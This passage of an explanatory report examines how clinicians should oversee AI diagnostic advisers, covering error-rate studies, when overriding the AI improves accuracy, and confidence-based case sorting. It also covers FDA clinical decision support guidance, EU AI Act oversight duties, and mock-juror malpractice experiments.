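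An AI system can also make dangerous decisions before reaching the correct diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 96 hospital admissions for heart problems, giving AI systems only the information available on each day. Of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, often by leaving out an urgent treatment or settling on a diagnosis too early. This figure combines GPT-5.6 Sol with much weaker models, so it probably overstates the risk from the best ones. It also covers only AI systems. Doctors make unsafe decisions on the way to correct diagnoses too, and finding out who makes more would require auditing doctors in the same way.

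Measuring rare errors takes very large studies. If no grave error occurs in a test on *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A perfect record in 76 emergency patients would therefore be compatible with a grave error in one patient out of 25. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with no grave errors.

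### Telling when the adviser is wrong

Even a clinician who knows things the software doesn't will improve on it only by overruling it in the right cases. Suppose the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Then:

accuracy of the two together = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if *c* ÷ *s* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). If the adviser is right 85% of the time, the clinician must be at least 5.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one to do better than the adviser. Brown, the more discerning of the two doctors in the example, corrected 8 of the adviser's 15 wrong answers (53%) and overruled 10 of its 85 right ones (12%). Her ratio was only 4.5, so she diagnosed two fewer patients correctly than the adviser did.

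The better the adviser, the fewer of its right answers a clinician can spoil and still improve accuracy overall. A clinician who corrects half of the errors of an adviser that is right 85% of the time breaks even by spoiling nearly 9% of its right answers. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, that limit falls to 2.6%. A clinician's judgement can therefore stop helping as advisers improve, even if the clinician gets no worse.

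Clinicians often miss bad advice. Chen and colleagues report that reviewers identified 115 harmful recommendations in Penda's records from 2024, and that 67 of them reached the final clinical notes. Some of those 67 may have matched what the clinician already intended, and Sivanathan and colleagues report that a follow-up review confirmed no harm to patients.

The study by Wu and colleagues gives more hope that clinicians have something to add. If the physicians had added every recommendation they received from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone. So the physicians had thought of useful actions that were missing from GPT-5.4's advice. However, GPT-5.4 was responding to the physicians' brief questions, and its advice might have included the same actions if it had been given the whole case and a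 careful prompt.

Another AI system could supply the second opinion. Wu and colleagues had one model review another's advice, and found that combinations of models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own work. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. If a second model catches the same mistakes as a doctor, the doctor's independent opinion of a written case adds little. But a second model cannot correct a false clinical note unless it has another source of information about the patient.

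How the clinician responds to a mistake also matters. Chen and colleagues went back to 150 points at which an AI system had first gone wrong. Rejecting the decision and asking the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem, the right action and the reason for it resolved 73.6%. However, 30.2% of these explained corrections led to a new potentially unsafe decision soon afterwards, compared with 19.7% after a simple rejection. A clinician who only senses that something is wrong would therefore be much less useful than one who can work out the right answer.

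### Which cases need a clinician's reasoning

A hospital could have a clinician reason independently about every patient. This gives the best chance of catching a false note and keeps clinicians practising skills they might otherwise lose. It also takes the most time and gives clinicians the most opportunities to change right answers to wrong ones.

A good test would take place in real clinics and record three answers for every patient: the clinician's before any advice, the AI's, and the final one. A panel would later determine the correct diagnosis without knowing who had given which answer. If the final answers were more accurate than the AI's, especially for dangerous conditions, independent reasoning on every case would be worth the effort. Penda's randomised trial included real visits but did not allow this comparison, because AI Consult commented on the clinicians' notes and gave no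 diagnosis of its own.

The hospital could instead divide cases by the software's confidence. In the earlier example, the adviser gave 60 answers with 95% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence, and alone it got about 57 and 28 of them right, or 85 in total. If clinicians only glance at the first group and reason carefully about the second, using the software's advice, they might raise the 28 to 32, for a total of 89. If they got only 24 of those 40 right, the total would fall to 81. Dividing cases this way therefore helps only if clinicians using the software's advice do better than the software alone on the low-confidence cases.

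Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system that sorted cases by its confidence in the diagnosis. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters that passed a confidence threshold, and in 87.0% of those that did not. Disagreement was about three and a half times as common below the threshold, so the system's confidence is a useful guide to when a clinician is likely to disagree. But the system and the clinician can agree on a wrong diagnosis, and the study included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis.

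An LLM working from the scribe's faulty note may still be very confident, so sorting patients by its confidence could put the woman with appendicitis in the group that nobody examines carefully. Sorting patients by type has a similar weakness, since she would count as a patient with chronic pain. Payne and colleagues want health systems to adjust oversight continually according to complexity, risk and results. In her case, a sensible rule would be for a clinician to see anyone with abdominal pain and a fever and take the history again, however confident the software is.

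The third possibility is to let AI decide some cases without a clinician. IDx-DR already does this for diabetic eye disease, a narrow task in which the photograph contains nearly everything the software needs. To extend this approach to new patients with undiagnosed symptoms, developers would need randomised trials that included emergencies and vague complaints, followed patients long enough to find missed diagnoses, and were large enough to measure how often grave diagnoses were missed. Such trials are scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical LLMs, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

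The right comparison also depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher share than following any of the AI systems they tested. For someone who would wait months for a specialist, an AI system somewhat worse than a specialist may still be much better than waiting. The woman in the emergency department already has a doctor, so AI alone would have to do better than that doctor advised by AI.

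## Regulation and malpractice law: what they require of the clinician

Regulators in the US and the European Union rely on clinicians to check a diagnostic adviser's recommendations, but don't require them to reach their own diagnosis first. Courts judge malpractice claims on what the clinician did, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that malpractice law may penalise doctors who disagree with AI.

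### The US test of independent review

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises clinicians, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

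1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or provides recommendations about it.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

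The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends and provides, not what the clinician does. FDA recommends that developers state in plain language whom the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about each patient and point out missing or unexpected data. One of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion partly because the doctor cannot find out which facts in the record it considered or which mattered most.

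Companies can sell exempt software without the FDA reviewing its accuracy, so a clinician's opportunity to check its advice replaces a regulator's review. That may be a weak substitute, since the physicians in Chanda's study could read the passages behind every answer and still often accepted wrong answers that seemed well supported.

In its guidance, FDA discusses automation bias and warns that urgency makes it worse, but it uses this mainly to decide whether clinicians would have time to review a recommendation. FDA adds that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, which is the closest the guidance comes to addressing whether clinicians actually review recommendations.

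### The 2026 revision

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the old and new versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA treated such software as a device because it did not offer the clinician a list of options. FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA could reverse this policy later.

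In one example in the guidance, software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In practice, the software itself would presumably determine which diagnoses are improbable. An LLM working from the scribe's faulty note might rule out appendicitis and show only Crohn's disease. The policy is therefore most lenient when the software is most confident, even if that confidence comes from a false fact.

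FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. It now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, because a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes no practical difference, since urgent software was already a device. But it does limit the new leniency, which covers only software that meets every criterion except the third. In their FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. The leniency covers that software, but not a version that predicts events in the next 24 hours.

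The revision also asks for less detail in explanations. Developers can summarise their general approach and put the most relevant information first. Doctors are more likely to read a short summary, but they can't tell from a description of how developers built an LLM that the LLM has the wrong duration for one patient's pain.

FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that use LLMs and other generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper for comment. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, the paper proposes requirements that depend on a device's clinical significance and autonomy, and a "competency assessment" modelled on physicians' training. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. That must refer to the US market, since Prof. Valmed, the LLM in the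 ALLIANCE trial, has European certification.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

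AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic advisers meet this definition, because European device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs diagnostic decisions. The definition does not cover a general chatbot that its developer never intended for medical use, even if a doctor pastes a patient's note into it.

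None of these duties applies to diagnostic devices yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028. The date is 2 December 2027 for emergency triage systems, which are on a separate list of high-risk uses. Systems already on the market when the rules begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for LLM advisers, because developers often replace the underlying model.

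The European Commission had proposed going further by exempting medical devices from most of the Act. The Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the July regulation allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where device law already gives equal protection. Lawmakers are also revising device law, and Parliament was expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a report by the Council of the EU. Article 14 could therefore apply to medical software in a different form by 2028.

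The July regulation also relaxed a duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support AI literacy. This change may matter less than it seems, because the physicians in Qazi's study followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. For the same reason, making clinicians "aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, may not do much to prevent it.

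### Two advisers under both sets of rules

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI advisers for its emergency department. One reads the patient's note and displays "Crohn's disease" with citations. The other waits for the doctor's plan and then warns that nobody has ruled out appendicitis or pregnancy.

In the US, the first adviser fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis. The new leniency should not apply, because appendicitis is a serious possibility and the decision is urgent. The developer could meet the third criterion by listing appendicitis second, since FDA accepts a prioritised list, but this might do little to stop the doctor anchoring on the first entry. If the developer also sold the software for routine outpatient clinics, it might well avoid FDA review.

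The second adviser does more to preserve the doctor's own reasoning, but it could be harder to exempt from the device rules. A list of tests to consider would meet the third criterion. A pop-up warning that the patient may need an operation tonight resembles the FDA's example of an alert for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis, which fails the third and fourth criteria. The developer could still sell the software, but would have to meet the device rules. That is reasonable, since a missed or false alarm could do serious harm, but it gives developers a reason to build software that lists tests rather than software that offers timely criticism.

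In the EU, both advisers would probably be high-risk devices. The first might comply with Article 14 by explaining its limits, warning about automation bias and letting the doctor reject the diagnosis. The second would also need these features, even though its user has already formed a plan. Article 14 does not require the doctor to answer first.

Both sets of rules therefore require that the clinician be able to check the advice, but not that the clinician reason independently. Article 14 might require more if regulators interpreted "effectively" strictly. A developer could then have to show that clinicians using the system catch a reasonable share of its errors, for example by measuring RSR. Unless regulators require such evidence, a system could meet the design requirements in either set of rules even if a doctor approves every diagnosis in two seconds.

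### Experiments with mock jurors

A doctor who is free to override an adviser may still worry about being sued for it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios in November that jurors may be harsher on such doctors. In the main study behind the article, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 adults (according to 2 Minute Medicine) to judge imaginary malpractice cases against a radiologist.

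In one case the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. They did so less often when AI had also found nothing wrong, but Bettelheim's article does not give those percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear from it. Many people would blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed whatever the software had found. Bernstein also warned, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that missing something AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

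An earlier experiment gave a more mixed result. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of either standard or nonstandard treatment. Participants judged accepting standard advice more reasonable than rejecting it. When the advice was nonstandard, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

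Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same dosing decision.

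| Treatment given | AI advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same treatment (accepted) | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard treatment (rejected) | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same treatment (accepted) | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard treatment (rejected) | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The published article prints one average as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

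Among US adults, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points whether the treatment was standard or nonstandard, while giving standard treatment raised it by 0.29 points. German physicians gave the most credit for agreeing with the AI when the treatment was nonstandard, a difference of 0.76 points. In that case, agreement made little difference to German adults' ratings.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. That seems right, but their results are less reassuring about independent judgement. US adults see a doctor who gives the standard treatment as somewhat less careful if AI recommended something else. The finding that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice are equivalent is also weaker than it sounds, because the test allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation. For US adults, that is about 0.8 points,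 nearly twice the effect of AI agreement.

The studies' results may differ partly because participants could learn more from the outcome in one study than in the other. In Bernstein's cases, the AI was clearly right and the radiologist clearly wrong. In the chemotherapy cases, the patient was harmed whichever dose she received, so nobody could be sure that the other dose would have been better. The questions also differed. Participants in one study judged which side should win, while those in the other judged how reasonable the decision was. Even the lowest average in the table, 4.73, is above the midpoint of the scale.

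Participants in both studies answered alone, without hearing the arguments of a full trial. Tacconelli's team also excluded nearly half of its 2,291 American participants, mostly because they failed attention checks or did not finish. According to Bettelheim, there are few legal precedents for how AI affects liability, so nobody can yet compare the participants' answers with real verdicts.

### When deferring is the safer choice

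Patients sue when they are harmed, so courts mostly see the cases in which a clinician was wrong to override the AI. If a radiologist correctly dismisses 50 false alarms and then dismisses a real one, jurors who hear only about the last alarm may think that the radiologist ignored a reliable warning.

Suppose a doctor and an adviser disagree, one of them is right, and either mistake would harm the patient equally. For the patient's sake, the doctor should override whenever he is more than 50% sure of his own diagnosis. But suppose a wrong override would cost him *k* times as much as wrongly deferring. To protect himself, he should override only if his confidence is above this threshold:

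*k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

If wrongly overriding the LLM brings 1.5 times as much liability as wrongly accepting its diagnosis, overriding is legally safer only when the doctor is more than 60% sure of his own diagnosis. If it brings three times as much, the threshold is 75%. At that threshold, a doctor who is 70% sure of appendicitis would be legally safer accepting the LLM's diagnosis of Crohn's disease, although the patient would be better off if he did not.

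Malpractice risk could undo much of the benefit of good interface design. A commit-first workflow preserves the doctor's own answer, but it also records every disagreement. If the doctor is wrong, the record shows either that he kept "appendicitis" against correct advice or that he had the right answer and abandoned it for Crohn's disease. The safest first entry may therefore be "abdominal pain, cause unclear", which commits him to no diagnosis and gives a critiquing system little to criticise.

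*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already keep such records by storing AI findings permanently with the images. It also cites a survey in which more than half of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Employers can also add to the pressure, as Penda did by comparing how often its clinicians left alerts unresolved.

Doctors can also protect themselves by ordering more tests. Bernstein expects some radiologists to request unnecessary follow-up scans when AI flags something they consider harmless. An extra scan could save the life of the woman with abdominal pain, but across thousands of false alarms, extra scans add costs and anxiety and make other patients wait longer.

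### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to tell jurors how often the software is wrong. In the *NEJM AI* study, participants sided with the patient less often when they learned the software's false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false, or its false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that miss something. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 18 of them along with 49 scans that show none. Its false discovery rate is 49 out of 67, or 73%, so a radiologist who dismisses an alarm is usually right. The patient's lawyer could fairly reply that an average does not excuse missing a clearly visible bleed. The rate would also have to come from similar patients, and many hospitals may not have measured it.

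Reading the scan twice may also reduce the blame a radiologist faces. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later experiment by Bernstein's team in which 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan once after AI flagged it, while 53% blamed one who had looked twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so participants were responding to the extra effort rather than a better result. Lower blame would reward the second look that a commit-first workflow depends on. But a second look takes time, more than half of participants still blamed the radiologist who took one, and radiologists could end up hurrying through it just to satisfy lawyers.

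The American Medical Association wants developers to bear more of the responsibility. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 it called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. There is a case for shifting responsibility to developers, since a doctor cannot inspect an LLM's training or correct its faults. Johns Hopkins researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators, apparently because physicians seem to control how the technology is used.

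A liability shield could make doctors defer even more, however. If it protected doctors who followed bad advice but not those who wrongly rejected good advice, *k* would rise and overriding would become even riskier. Protecting both choices when the doctor had recorded a sensible reason would avoid this, although doctors might soon paste the same reason into every patient's record. Developers liable for missed diagnoses might also add more alerts, because false alarms would take up the doctor's time but cost the developers little.

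If a patient is harmed, developers could resist paying damages by pointing to the fourth criterion in US law for avoiding FDA review. It requires them to intend that clinicians use their own judgement and not rely primarily on the software, which supports an argument that the clinician was responsible. But a doctor with six patients waiting might not have had time to read the information provided for checking the advice.
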